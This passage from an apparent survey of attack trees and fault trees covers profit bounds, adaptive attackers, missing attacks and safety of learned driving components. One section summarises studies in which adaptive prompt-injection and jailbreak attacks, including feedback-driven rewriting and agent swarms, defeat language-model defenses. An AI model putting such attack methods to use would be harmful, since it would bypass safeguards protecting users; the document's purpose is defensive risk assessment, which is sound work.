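- AND: U(A and B) ≤ the smaller of U(A) and U(B)
- OR: U(A or B) ≤ U(A) + U(B)

The AND rule holds because an attacker who needs both A and B cannot do better than one who needs only A. The OR rule requires that the two branches share no steps. If they share steps, the analyst divides the cost and penalty of each shared step by the number of times it occurs. This makes the attack look easier than it is, so the bound remains safe.

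These rules are fast, but their bounds can be loose. In the password example, the password alone would be worth 40 and the badge alone 30, so the bound is 30, but the true value is 5. The bound proves the organization secure only if the prize is 40 or less, although attacking is unprofitable for any prize up to 80.

The other way to get an upper bound is to analyze an attacker more powerful than any real one. Allowing unlimited attempts does this and also simplifies the mathematics. Lenin observes that the calculations get harder as the models approach reality and easier again once the attacker has "supernatural abilities". The infinite repetition model is equivalent to the failure-free model, in which a step either succeeds or gets the attacker caught. If one attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, fails quietly with probability 0.4 and leads to capture with probability 0.1, an attacker who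 keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 5/6.

In that model, capture still ends the attack. Lenin points out that some real attackers carry on after being detected, so a bound that leaves them out is not safe. *New Efficient Utility Upper Bounds for the Fully Adaptive Model of Attack Trees* (Buldas and Lenin, 2013) therefore lets the attacker pay the penalty and continue. In this failure-free model, every step eventually succeeds, at an expected expense of E/p, where E is the cost of one attempt, including expected penalties, and p is its probability of success. The order of the steps makes no difference. Because no step can ultimately fail, an optimal attacker has no need to adapt and can fix the whole plan before starting.

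The remaining problem is to find the cheapest set of leaves that makes the root true and compare its cost with the prize. Lenin proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof starts from vertex cover, a known hard problem that asks whether a given number of points in a network is enough to touch every line. Each point becomes an attack step of cost 1, each line becomes an OR gate over the two points it joins, and all the OR gates go under one AND gate. The cheapest attack is then the smallest cover.

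Repeated leaves make the problem hard, and leaves repeat because each point usually lies on several lines. If no leaf repeats, Schneier's rule for his safe gives the exact answer, provided the analyst replaces the price of one attempt with the expected price of success. Lenin's tools use rules of this kind and handle trees with tens of thousands of leaves. He also considers NP-completeness an improvement, because solving attack games is generally thought to be harder still, and nobody had shown that the earlier models were no harder than NP-complete.

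The simplification can lead the defender to add more security than necessary. To pass the test in the password example, the company must raise the cost of a password attempt from 10 to 30, although 15 would deter an intruder who has one attempt at each step. Lenin calls this over-securing and accepts it in exchange for a reliable verdict. He also tried limiting the attacker's budget in the model, but this complicated the analysis even for a tree with a single leaf, and the results were hardly more precise unless the analyst knew the value of the prize very accurately.

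### Lockouts, lucky breaks and blind choices

The assumption of unlimited attempts at constant odds doesn't fit a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, treat this case exactly. Their graphs are built by nesting series, in which the attacker must defeat controls one after another, and parallel blocks, in which any one branch is enough. Such a graph is an attack tree with OR gates and ordered AND gates in which each leaf occurs once. The chance of defeating a control depends on how many times the attacker has already failed against it, and the control locks permanently after a set number of failures. The attacker can switch between reachable controls at any time. A success after time T is worth e^(−λT), where the constant λ sets how quickly that value falls.

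The number of possible plans grows exponentially, but Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker can follow the best plan by giving each control a score and always attempting the available control with the highest score. The score depends on the control's surroundings in the graph and on the failures so far, and a computer can calculate all the scores in polynomial time. The analyst can therefore evaluate an adaptive attacker without listing the plans, and can then spread a fixed amount of protection over the controls to hinder that attacker most.

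One of their examples shows what can go wrong if an analyst splits the tree into separate routes. Control A always falls but takes 2.5 units of time. Control B always falls in 1 unit and exposes 20 more controls, each of which takes 0.1 units and falls with probability 0.1. If the analyst draws 20 separate routes, each with its own copy of B, A looks best, with a value of 0.0821. An attacker who knows that B has to fall only once earns 0.1769, more than twice as much.

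The result does not replace the Estonian models, because its attacker spends time but no money. Failure costs nothing, so the attacker always tries, and the result does not address whether an attack is profitable.

In attack-fault trees the attacker can also adapt to accidents. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the example of a system that stops if either of its two components goes down. A component goes down if it suffers a random fault, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who must commit before seeing any faults has to attack both components, spending 20, to succeed with probability 0.75. An attacker who sees the faults first can reach the same probability by attacking one faulty component, if there is one, and spends at most 10 and on average 7.5. With four possible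 fault patterns and four possible responses to each, this tree of four leaves has 4⁴ = 256 strategies. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoids listing them by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram and treating that as a Markov decision process, a model in which chance events alternate with choices. He applied the method to an oil pipeline.

The attacker does not control every choice in an attack. In Horne, Mauw and Tiu's *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*, an intruder who wants to disrupt a database can attack the network, causing 20 seconds of downtime, or kill a node. Killing the master node causes 100 seconds of downtime, and killing a data node causes 2. An ordinary OR gate takes the maximum of the three, 100 seconds. If the defender has arranged the system so that intruders cannot tell the nodes apart, Horne and colleagues mark the choice between nodes as external and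 take the minimum of its two values instead of the maximum. The expected worst case is then the larger of 20 and 2, which is 20 seconds. This assumes that the intruder always hits the wrong node. If the intruder were equally likely to hit either node, the average would be 51 seconds and killing a node would be the better plan, so an analyst should use the minimum only if the defender controls the choice.

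### Defenders who answer back

In the trees in the last two sections of the ladder, the defender acts at most once, before the attack begins. Attack-defense trees allow a longer exchange, and Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) prove in *Attack—Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that these trees can represent every game in that class. This result answers the objection that trees are static and so cannot describe a contest.

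The class consists of two-player games in which the players take turns, represented as a tree of moves. Every play ends in a win for one player and a loss for the other. The theorem compares these games with attack-defense trees only on what the paper calls satisfiability, which is whether a given player can succeed whatever the other does. In an attack-defense tree, a goal with a countermeasure attached succeeds if the goal itself succeeds and the countermeasure does not. Kordy and colleagues show how to convert any such game into an attack-defense tree, and any attack-defense tree into a game, so that the same player wins both.

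A game can be converted into a tree by making each move an OR gate over the player's options and attaching the rest of the game to each option as the opponent's countermeasure. Each situation in the game has its own leaves, so a complete plan, with a reply to every move, becomes one fixed setting of the leaves. Converting a tree into a game is harder because games have no equivalent of an AND gate, so the opponent is given a choice instead. If an attacker needs both a password and a badge, the defender picks one of the two, and the attacker has to show that they can get it. Since the defender may pick either one, the attacker is sure to succeed only if they can get both.

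The theorem does not cover partial successes, victories with heavy losses or results that harm both sides. It also assumes that each player sees every earlier move, so it does not cover the hijacker who does not know whether there are marshals on the plane. Kordy and colleagues leave costs, other kinds of payoff and hidden information to future work.

The restriction to satisfiability also removes most of the strategy. In these trees an action costs nothing and never harms the player who takes it. Both sides may as well take every action they have, so one pass from the leaves to the root determines who wins. Real defenders face harder decisions, such as which of two countermeasures to buy, because their budgets are limited. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) notes that analysts had assigned numerical values only to the attacker's actions, and develops algorithms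 for trees in which both sides pay. These algorithms calculate a Pareto front, which here is the list of best trade-offs between the defender's spending and the cost of the attack.

### What the attacker never learns

The attackers in the Estonian models learn whether a listed step has worked, but the result never changes their estimate of any probability. The leaf value 0.5 for the password can mean that each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5. It can also mean that the step always works at half of all companies and never works at the others. A single attempt has the same odds in both cases, but in the second case a failure shows that repeating the step would waste money. If both steps work this second way, the intruder with unlimited attempts expects +5 instead of +40.

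That error is harmless to the defender, because it overestimates the attacker. Learning can also make the model underestimate the attacker. Suppose that each first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, but a failure teaches the intruder enough that the second attempt always works. The password then costs an expected 15 and the badge 30, and the intruder expects 100 − 45 = +55. This is more than the +40 of the failure-free model, so that model no longer gives an upper bound. Tan and colleagues rule out such improvement by assuming that the chance of success never rises after a failure.

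None of these attackers would pay for research of the kind that Brown and Cox describe. An attacker who follows the recurrence has no reason to buy a step that only reveals which plan will work, because that step does not help make the root true. *Calculating adversarial risk from attack trees* partly addresses this limitation by replacing each fixed probability with a function, so that a larger investment in a step gives a better chance of success. However, the analyst sets the function in advance, and results during the attack do not change it.

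Models outside this family can let the attacker revise beliefs. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), the attacker holds a belief about whether the defender has patched each vulnerability. A failed exploit strengthens its belief that the vulnerability is patched, and the attacker returns to reconnaissance or tries another path. The simulation prunes or expands the attack tree as these beliefs change. The tree's leaves correspond to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of known attacker behavior, so the added branches presumably use methods already described.

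None of these trees includes an attack method that nobody has described. The published upper bounds can guarantee that no attack is profitable, but only if the tree contains all reasonable attack steps. Lenin does not expect analysts to find every threat, and he accepts that a successful attack missing from the model falsifies the model.

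## What if the attacker finds a step the tree does not contain?

The upper bounds on profit require the tree to contain every step the attacker might take. To check this, an analyst needs a definition of what counts as a missing attack. The analyst cannot get that definition from the tree alone, because the tree shows only what its author included.

### Missing compared with what?

Formal definitions usually treat an attack tree as a set of action sequences. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, point out that these definitions leave out the goal at the root. In their example, a tree for stealing money from a cash machine, one branch represents four sequences for obtaining a bank card and its PIN, such as getting the card from a customer and then the PIN. Changing the root label to "steal the manager's car" would not change the sequences. The analyst therefore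 needs a separate test of whether a sequence achieves the goal. Mantel and Probst identify three choices that any such test involves, and all three arise for the email assistant.

- **Purity:** may other people's actions be mixed in with the attacker's? The assistant might send the data only after an employee clicks "approve".
- **Persistence:** must the goal stay achieved, or is once enough? The company might delete the message from the outsider's mailbox a minute later.
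- **Causality:** how certain must it be that the attack produced the result? The assistant might have sent the same file to the same person by mistake.

Two analysts who choose differently will disagree about which attacks a tree misses.

*Attack Trees: A Notion of Missing Attacks*, by Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, defines missing attacks by comparing the tree with a model of the system. The model is a set of states joined by arrows that represent actions, and an attack is a path through it. The tree has a missing attack if the system allows a sequence of actions that the tree does not cover, and an extra attack if the tree lists a sequence that the system does not allow.

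In their example, a thief who wants a document must deactivate an alarm AND pass through a door. The AND gate allows either order. If the building's alarm has its switch outside, the tree includes an attack that fails: going through the door first. Now suppose the analyst has an alarm like this at home and therefore draws an ordered AND gate, with the alarm first. If the building's alarm has its switch inside and allows a short delay, the tree misses the attack that works, which is to go through the door and then deactivate the alarm.

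Pinchinat and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree covers one given attack is NP-complete. Their method for deciding whether any attack is missing uses that test as a subroutine. Other researchers generate the tree from the model instead. Their software searches the model for paths to the goal, joins them under an OR gate, and merges the common parts to make the tree readable.

Checking a tree against a model and generating a tree from one can both produce a tree that contains exactly the attacks possible in the model, but neither compares those attacks with the ones possible in reality. Pinchinat and colleagues mention that attacks can be missing because the model is too coarse. Their definitions also start from a fixed set of all the actions the attacker can execute. If somebody invents a new kind of action, no path in the model contains it, so the tree can pass the check without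 it.

### Defenses tested twice

Machine learning offers good evidence about *R*, because researchers can test a defense first against a fixed collection of attacks and then against attackers who see the results and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses of language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. On a subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and picked the method they thought most likely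 to beat each defense, so the rates describe a determined attacker, not a typical one.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks with prompt injections, most of which a working browser agent had encountered on live websites. They first replayed the injections unchanged. When one failed, language models rewrote it using feedback from the target, for up to 64 attempts per task.

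| Test | Target | Success with fixed attacks | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defenses that change the prompt | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Chen and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

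After adaptation, the rates were lower when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, than when the attacker only wanted a wrong answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 7.90 percent for changes and 40.57 percent for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' attacker could also reset the target and examine what it had done, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant cannot do.

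The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, adaptation raised the highest success rate, averaged over several defenses, from 21.7 to 41.8 percent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time and ordinary ones 4.2 percent against Progent, a defense that works outside the model and restricts which tools the agent may use. This result comes from one hand-written adaptive attack on one defense, and the paper calls the contrast with other defenses "suggestive, not conclusive".

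A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust. *RAISED* (2026) presents another defense and tests it against an automated attacker that improves by trial and error. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that this failure does not show the defense to be robust, and it claims protection only against fixed attacks.

Public contests test models against many people at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations of the models' policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success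 rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

For every model in this contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the participants were running out of attacks. However, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so many of the successes may be rewordings of a few discoveries. One template worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participants also knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find that out.

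Developers have become good at stopping known attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates worked on at most 0.2 percent of them, despite roughly 50,000 attempts per model. The strongest adaptive method worked on 5.0 to 8.8 percent, depending on the model.

Research on image classifiers followed the same pattern earlier. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. In *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) write that most defenses gave limited protection or eventually failed against adapted attacks, with a partial exception for adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacks. Other researchers adapted existing attacks to get around Blacklight,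 a defense that rejects suspicious series of queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that Blacklight could respond by hiding its rejections, but expect that an attacker could then work out when they occurred. An analyst can add each of these moves to an attack-defense tree, but only after somebody has thought of it.

### A wrong number or a missing leaf

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish two abilities that people conflate when they call an attacker "adaptive". The attacker can tune existing controls or invent new ones. In an attack tree, tuning changes the probability of a leaf, while inventing a control can add a leaf.

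In the tree for the email assistant, a planted instruction gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If an adaptive attacker instead gets through 65 percent of the time, about the rate Chen and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, the probability of the attack branch rises from 0.006 to 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and that of the root from 0.008 to about 0.197. The original root estimate was too low by a factor of about 25, but the tree's structure was right, and a test with adaptive attackers is enough to correct the estimate.

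Now suppose instead that all four numbers are right, but the undrawn route through calendar invitations leaks data with probability 0.05. The true risk is 1 − 0.992 × 0.95, or about 0.058, roughly seven times the calculated figure. Measuring the four leaves more carefully would still give 0.008 at the root, and no calculation on the tree can reveal the mistake. Counting actual leaks might show that the total is too low, but not whether a leaf is missing or a listed probability is wrong. This check may also be unavailable for rare disasters, because there may be no past events to count.

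Most of the evidence from language models concerns wrong probabilities rather than missing leaves. Nasr and colleagues say they did not need fundamentally new attacks, because existing ideas were enough when applied carefully. Every successful prompt injection in these tests would also fit under the leaf "the agent follows them". An analyst can always avoid missing leaves by making the leaves broad enough. In the extreme case, a tree with the single leaf "data leaks somehow" is complete, but the analyst then has to estimate the whole risk directly, without help from the tree.

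The estimate for a broad leaf also depends heavily on who does the testing. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested models in 100 synthetic scenarios, using groups of 16 cooperating agents as the attacker. When the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, they failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in a single scenario within 150 queries. If the trials are independent, no successes in 100 means that the success rate is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of up to 320. The 3 percent limit allows for luck in the choice of scenarios but not for a better attacker, so test data can correct a leaf probability only for attackers about as capable as the testers. These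 rates also don't carry over directly to a product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses outside the model and asked only for harmless actions.

A tree can instead have one leaf for each known type of attack. These leaves give the defender more information than broad ones, but the list goes out of date. Chen and colleagues had to extend the catalog from an earlier version of their benchmark because they often saw new types of attack on live websites.

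Kurakin and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing such a list. Their attacking agents work from a database of strategies, which resembles a set of leaves. When a successful attack matches no entry, a language model can add one. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all of the first 150 queries.

| Strategies available to the attacker | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
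|---|---|---|
| None, and no new entries | 91% | 35% |
| Prepared list, no new entries | 73% | 34% |
| Starts empty, new entries allowed | 61% | 5% |

The prepared list helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one. The stronger attacker benefited from recording its own discoveries and reusing them in later scenarios. An analyst whose tree had only the prepared list as its leaves would have missed those discoveries. They may already have been known elsewhere, and the experiment covers only one defending model.

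The self-extending database casts doubt on the 2024 claim by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues that inventing new controls is "a faculty strictly human so far". So does *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained. The evaluation held out whole scenarios and classes of earlier successful attacks. The paper reports that the model finds novel and diverse attacks, but the evidence for their diversity is the researchers' own reading of them.

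### An attack tree with a query limit

The most direct attempt to keep attacks on machine learning inside a tree is Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*. An evasion attack makes small changes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. Yamaguchi and Aoki drew trees for three image classifiers, which recognized road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and items of clothing. Each tree had between 58 and 77 nodes, and its leaves included published methods for altering images as well as ordinary steps such as gaining access to the system. The calculation has three stages:

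- method: error rate × frequency
- scenario: the highest value among its methods × the probabilities of the ordinary steps
- higher branches: a weighted sum of the branches below, where the weights represent how often attackers take each one

Yamaguchi and Aoki measured only the error rates, by running 13 attack programs on 50 test images and recording how often the classifier was wrong. They set the other numbers by hand. For example, they set the frequency to 0.9 for methods in a public software library and 0.7 for the rest, because a ready-made tool is easier to use.

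For the clothing classifier, the root probability was 1.05 × 10⁻³. When Yamaguchi and Aoki compared defenses, they measured the error rates again after adversarial training, and the root probability rose to 1.58 × 10⁻³. The training had stopped most of the other attacks but made one of the easiest more effective. The tree method worked well here, since new data corrected a leaf and showed that a plausible defense would backfire.

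The defense that helped most was a limit on queries. Many evasion attacks send the classifier one altered image after another and observe its answers. The analyst can therefore also record in the tree the number of queries each attack needs, and combine these numbers in the same way as the prices in the tree for the safe. For the clothing classifier, the attack that needed the fewest queries took 50. It uses them to build an imitation of the classifier and then attacks the imitation. The methods that attack the classifier directly all needed more than 50. Yamaguchi and Aoki assumed that the system would block any account that went over the limit, and set the probability of every method that needed more than 50 queries to zero. The root probability fell to 2.79 × 10⁻⁵, about one thirty-seventh of its original value.

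The zeros were not measured, and they are correct only if nobody finds a direct method that needs 50 queries or fewer, or a way around the account limit. Yamaguchi and Aoki don't state this assumption, and their experiment cannot test it. One listed method had a success value of 0.56 with 100 queries. If somebody got the same result with 50, the limit would no longer stop that method, and the root probability would rise back toward 1.05 × 10⁻³. Such improvements are likely, since Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that attacks relying only on a classifier's answers are becoming more effective.

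The weights also don't account for attackers who react to defences. Yamaguchi and Aoki gave direct queries a weight of 0.6 where the attacker's other options were full knowledge of the classifier or an imitation of it. The query limit closes the direct-query branch but leaves its weight in place. The calculation therefore counts attackers who would have used direct queries as failing, when they might build an imitation instead.

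### Generating trees in minutes

One response to outdated trees is to redraw them more often. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon Web Services that builds attack trees from an application's source code. One language-model agent reads the code, another lists threats, and further agents draw a tree for each threat and propose defenses. The system also matches each attack step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK. Experts can correct the results at three points along the way.

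Leo and colleagues tested it on seven sample applications, including a chatbot, a travel booking site and a healthcare analytics system. A run took about nine minutes on average, cost $7.78 and produced around 240 attack steps. A single request to the same language model cost $1.33 and produced 87 steps.

Three language-model raters scored the output, and a fourth model checked their scores and could only confirm or lower them. The full system's trees averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The single request's trees scored 0.59, but its threat descriptions and defenses scored higher than the full system's. A model from a different family independently scored a sample of the output and gave slightly higher scores than the raters.

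None of this measures missing attacks. Completeness is one of the six criteria for trees, but a missing attack can lower the score only if the models rating the tree can identify it. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would not catch blind spots common to both model families. They leave the final check to human experts, but the published scores do not depend on that review. The number of steps, 240 compared with 87, does not measure completeness either, because nobody knows how many steps there should be. The trees also covered 98 percent of the broad categories of attacker behavior in ATT&CK, but this figure depends on how steps were matched to techniques, and the raters found only 29 percent of the matches defensible.

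Testing whether the generated trees are complete would require attacks found by other means, such as past break-ins or professional penetration tests of the same applications. Researchers could then count how many of these attacks the trees contain. Leo and colleagues plan to check their attack paths against libraries of executable attacks, which would identify listed attacks that do not work but not attacks missing from the trees.

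Fast generation does help when the application changes, or when somebody publishes a new method and the model or catalog behind the generator includes it. The tree lacks a new step until somebody describes it and the analyst redraws the tree. ThreatForest can shorten the redrawing from months to minutes, plus the time for expert review, but it does not get new steps described any sooner. Kurakin and colleagues' agents found new strategies by attacking a running model and studying the results, whereas ThreatForest only reads source code. A company could run similar agents against its own systems and add whatever they found to the next tree. That tree would then lack only the steps that real attackers found and the company's agents did not.

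## What happens to a fault tree when a learned component causes harm without breaking?

Harm can occur with no attacker and no broken part. A car's object detector may miss a stopped truck when the sun is low, even though the camera works and the software runs as installed. The detector is a learned component, meaning its behavior comes from training rather than a written specification. An ordinary fault tree for a collision has a leaf called "detector failed", and the analyst has to decide whether a miss like this makes the leaf true.

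### What counts as a failure?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts a definition from a software engineering standard, under which a component fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it "within specified limits". A relay's data sheet states its limits, but a detector has nothing comparable. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a complex autonomous system, because its surroundings are too unpredictable. A complete specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and engineers train detectors because they cannot do that.

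Even with an agreed target, performance comes in degrees. A detector can place a truck half a meter too far to the left, or detect it in only nine frames out of ten. One missed frame usually does no harm, but two seconds of missed frames can cause a crash.

Performance also depends on the scene. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get the identical image wrong every time. Unlike hardware breakdowns, its errors are not random, and its failure probability is the total probability of meeting the images it gets wrong. If the car moves to a foggier city, this probability rises even though the network has not changed.

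The car industry has a vocabulary for such cases. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from vehicles in which nothing has malfunctioned. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain its two main terms in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a component that works as built. The weakness can be in the specification, such as a detection range too short for the roads the car will use, or in the performance, such as a low detection rate. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as bad weather or an object that looks unusual, that causes the weakness to produce a harmful output.

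Gansch and Adee classify what an analyst may not know about such a system. They imagine a universe that contains only two planets.

- **Randomness** (aleatory uncertainty): a model that records how often each planet visits each region gives only a probability of finding it there now.
- **Known gaps in knowledge** (epistemic uncertainty): the planets are lumpy and not the perfect points that the equations assume, or the analyst has observed them only a few times. Better equations or more observations narrow the gap.
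- **Things missing from the model** (ontological uncertainty): there is a third planet. The analyst finds out only when the other two move in a way that the model cannot explain.

In a fault tree, randomness corresponds to a leaf's probability, a known gap to doubt about the value of that probability, and a missing thing to a leaf that nobody drew. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between known gaps and missing things is blurred. An analyst who knows that low sun blinds the detector but not how often has a known gap, while one who has never thought of the sun has a missing leaf. (Their own remedy is a Bayesian network with a state for unknown objects.)

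### A stop that takes 2.85 seconds

Suppose a car has 2.8 seconds to stop after an obstacle comes into view. It must detect the obstacle, plan a response and brake, and braking takes 1.0 second. The engineers count detection as failed if it takes more than 1.0 second, and they apply the same limit to planning. The fault tree joins these two failures and brake failure with an OR gate.

One day detection takes 0.9 seconds and planning takes 0.95. The total is 0.9 + 0.95 + 1.0 = 2.85 seconds, and the car hits the obstacle. Every leaf is false, so the tree's top event is also false, even though the accident happened.

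The problem is the limits, which together allow 3.0 seconds. If the engineers lower both limits to 0.9 seconds, the tree includes every late stop, but it also counts some safe stops as accidents. For example, if detection takes 0.95 seconds and planning takes 0.6, the leaf "detection failed" is true even though the car stops safely in 2.55 seconds.

Finer leaves reduce this error. The analyst can replace the single leaf for slow detection with one for each band of times, such as 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, and do the same for planning. The top event then occurs for every pair of bands that could add up to too long a delay. The table assumes that the detection and planning times are independent, that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0 second, and that the brakes always work.

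| Leaves for detection and planning | Calculated probability of a late stop |
|---|---|
| One each, limit 1.0 second | 0 |
| One each, limit 0.9 seconds | 0.36 |
| Bands of 0.1 second | 0.12 |
| Bands of 0.05 seconds | 0.10 |
| Bands of 0.01 second | 0.084 |
| Exact answer | 0.08 |

The analyst can make the tree as accurate as they like by using narrower bands, but the tree grows. The version with the narrowest bands needs 100 leaves and 210 pairs for a problem with two uncertain quantities. The leaves are also no longer independent, because detection cannot take two different times at once, so the analyst has to add up the probabilities of the pairs instead of using the ordinary OR rule. Another option is to make the top event depend on a sum, as Boeing's engineers did with cabin leaks. This gives the exact answer, but it comes entirely from the addition and not from the gates. *SOTIF-Analysis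 Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) proposes a tree based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "detection is slow" can be partly true.

None of these refinements helps if the detection and planning times are related. Suppose fog slows both, and in the extreme case they always take equally long. Each time has the same distribution as before, but the probability of a late stop rises from 0.08 to 0.2. To get this right, the tree must include the cause the two delays share, which here is the weather.

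### Trees that contain the conditions

Several researchers have therefore put the insufficiencies and their triggers into the tree. In a collision branch, an AND gate might combine a truck in the lane, low sun shining into the camera, and a detector that is weak against glare. Zeller (2022), in *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)*, combines functional insufficiencies and ordinary failures in a single tree. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021), in *PANORover*, had already analyzed both kinds of problem on a self-driving toy vehicle.

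Czarnecki and Kuwajima also account for time. Their STEAM model describes errors as patterns over many frames, and their MoSAFE method identifies the dangerous ones. In their main example, a car travels at 15 meters per second toward a stationary vehicle 117.5 meters ahead. It should brake gently and stop 5 meters short. If the detector loses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may speed up.

The method starts from the crash and works backward. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that braking interruptions totaling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, and that the most severe class of injury becomes possible only above 3.57 seconds. One continuous gap at the worst moment does more damage than several short ones of the same total length, so they need to analyze only single gaps. They then trace the gap back through the planner and the tracker, which keeps an object on record for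 a few frames after the detector loses it. Engineers wrote both programs by hand, so an analyst can reason about them, but the reasoning stops at the detector, which is a neural network. At ten frames per second, the resulting leaf is "the detector misses the vehicle in 19 or more of 150 frames", and its probability has to come from tests on recordings.

The leaf in this tree is still either true or false, but its definition accounts for how long the error lasts and how much the rest of the car can tolerate. The method also covers errors that combine. Missed frames and an underestimate of the car's speed can both weaken the braking, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima set the limit for missed frames by assuming the worst speed estimate that still counts as normal. The same rule solves the 2.8-second problem. If planning times up to 0.95 seconds count as normal, detection must count as too slow above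 0.85 seconds, so a detection time of 0.9 seconds makes the leaf true. Like the 0.9-second limit in the table, the rule is conservative.

The method was tested on a real self-driving software stack running in a detailed simulator. With parameters matched to that car, the model predicted that 16 missed frames or fewer were safe. The detector's output was then removed at the worst moment for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, with 100 runs for each length. There were no collisions at 23 frames, collisions in 17 percent of runs at 24, and collisions in every run at 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because it assumed full acceleration during the gap. Because the misses were artificial, the experiment tested the limit but not how often the detector would reach it. It also covered only one kind of scene, although the paper also models others, such as yielding at a stop sign.

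### Conditions nobody has listed

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers are expected to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always feasible, or even necessary. A detector may miss an object because of something in the background or a noise pattern that nobody can describe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would divide the driving environment into classes, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measure the rate of dangerous error patterns in each. An analyst could then measure how often the detector fails in heavy rain without knowing why.

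This replaces a hard question about causes with a need for data, and Patel and Jung (2026) show in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the need is large. They studied a detector that finds cars in laser scans and discards its less certain detections to limit the share of accepted detections that are wrong. They chose the cutoff in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the limit still held in another, such as rain. Neither of the two public driving datasets they used had enough independent recordings to show that any limit was met. Frames from one drive resemble one another, so thousands of frames may amount to only a few independent observations. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent anyway, some cutoffs no longer met the limit at long distances and in rain. The cutoffs that did meet it discarded most of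 the cars the detector had correctly found.

To be 95 percent confident that something goes wrong less than once in a hundred drives, a tester needs about 300 independent drives without a failure. The tester needs that many for each class of conditions.

The set of classes can be incomplete. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search for missing classes. Experts draw a diagram of the conditions they think cause missed detections. Software then compares the diagram with recorded scenes and picks out the ones that would be surprising if the diagram were right. The experts look at these scenes, add other possible causes to the diagram, and check whether fewer scenes are now surprising.

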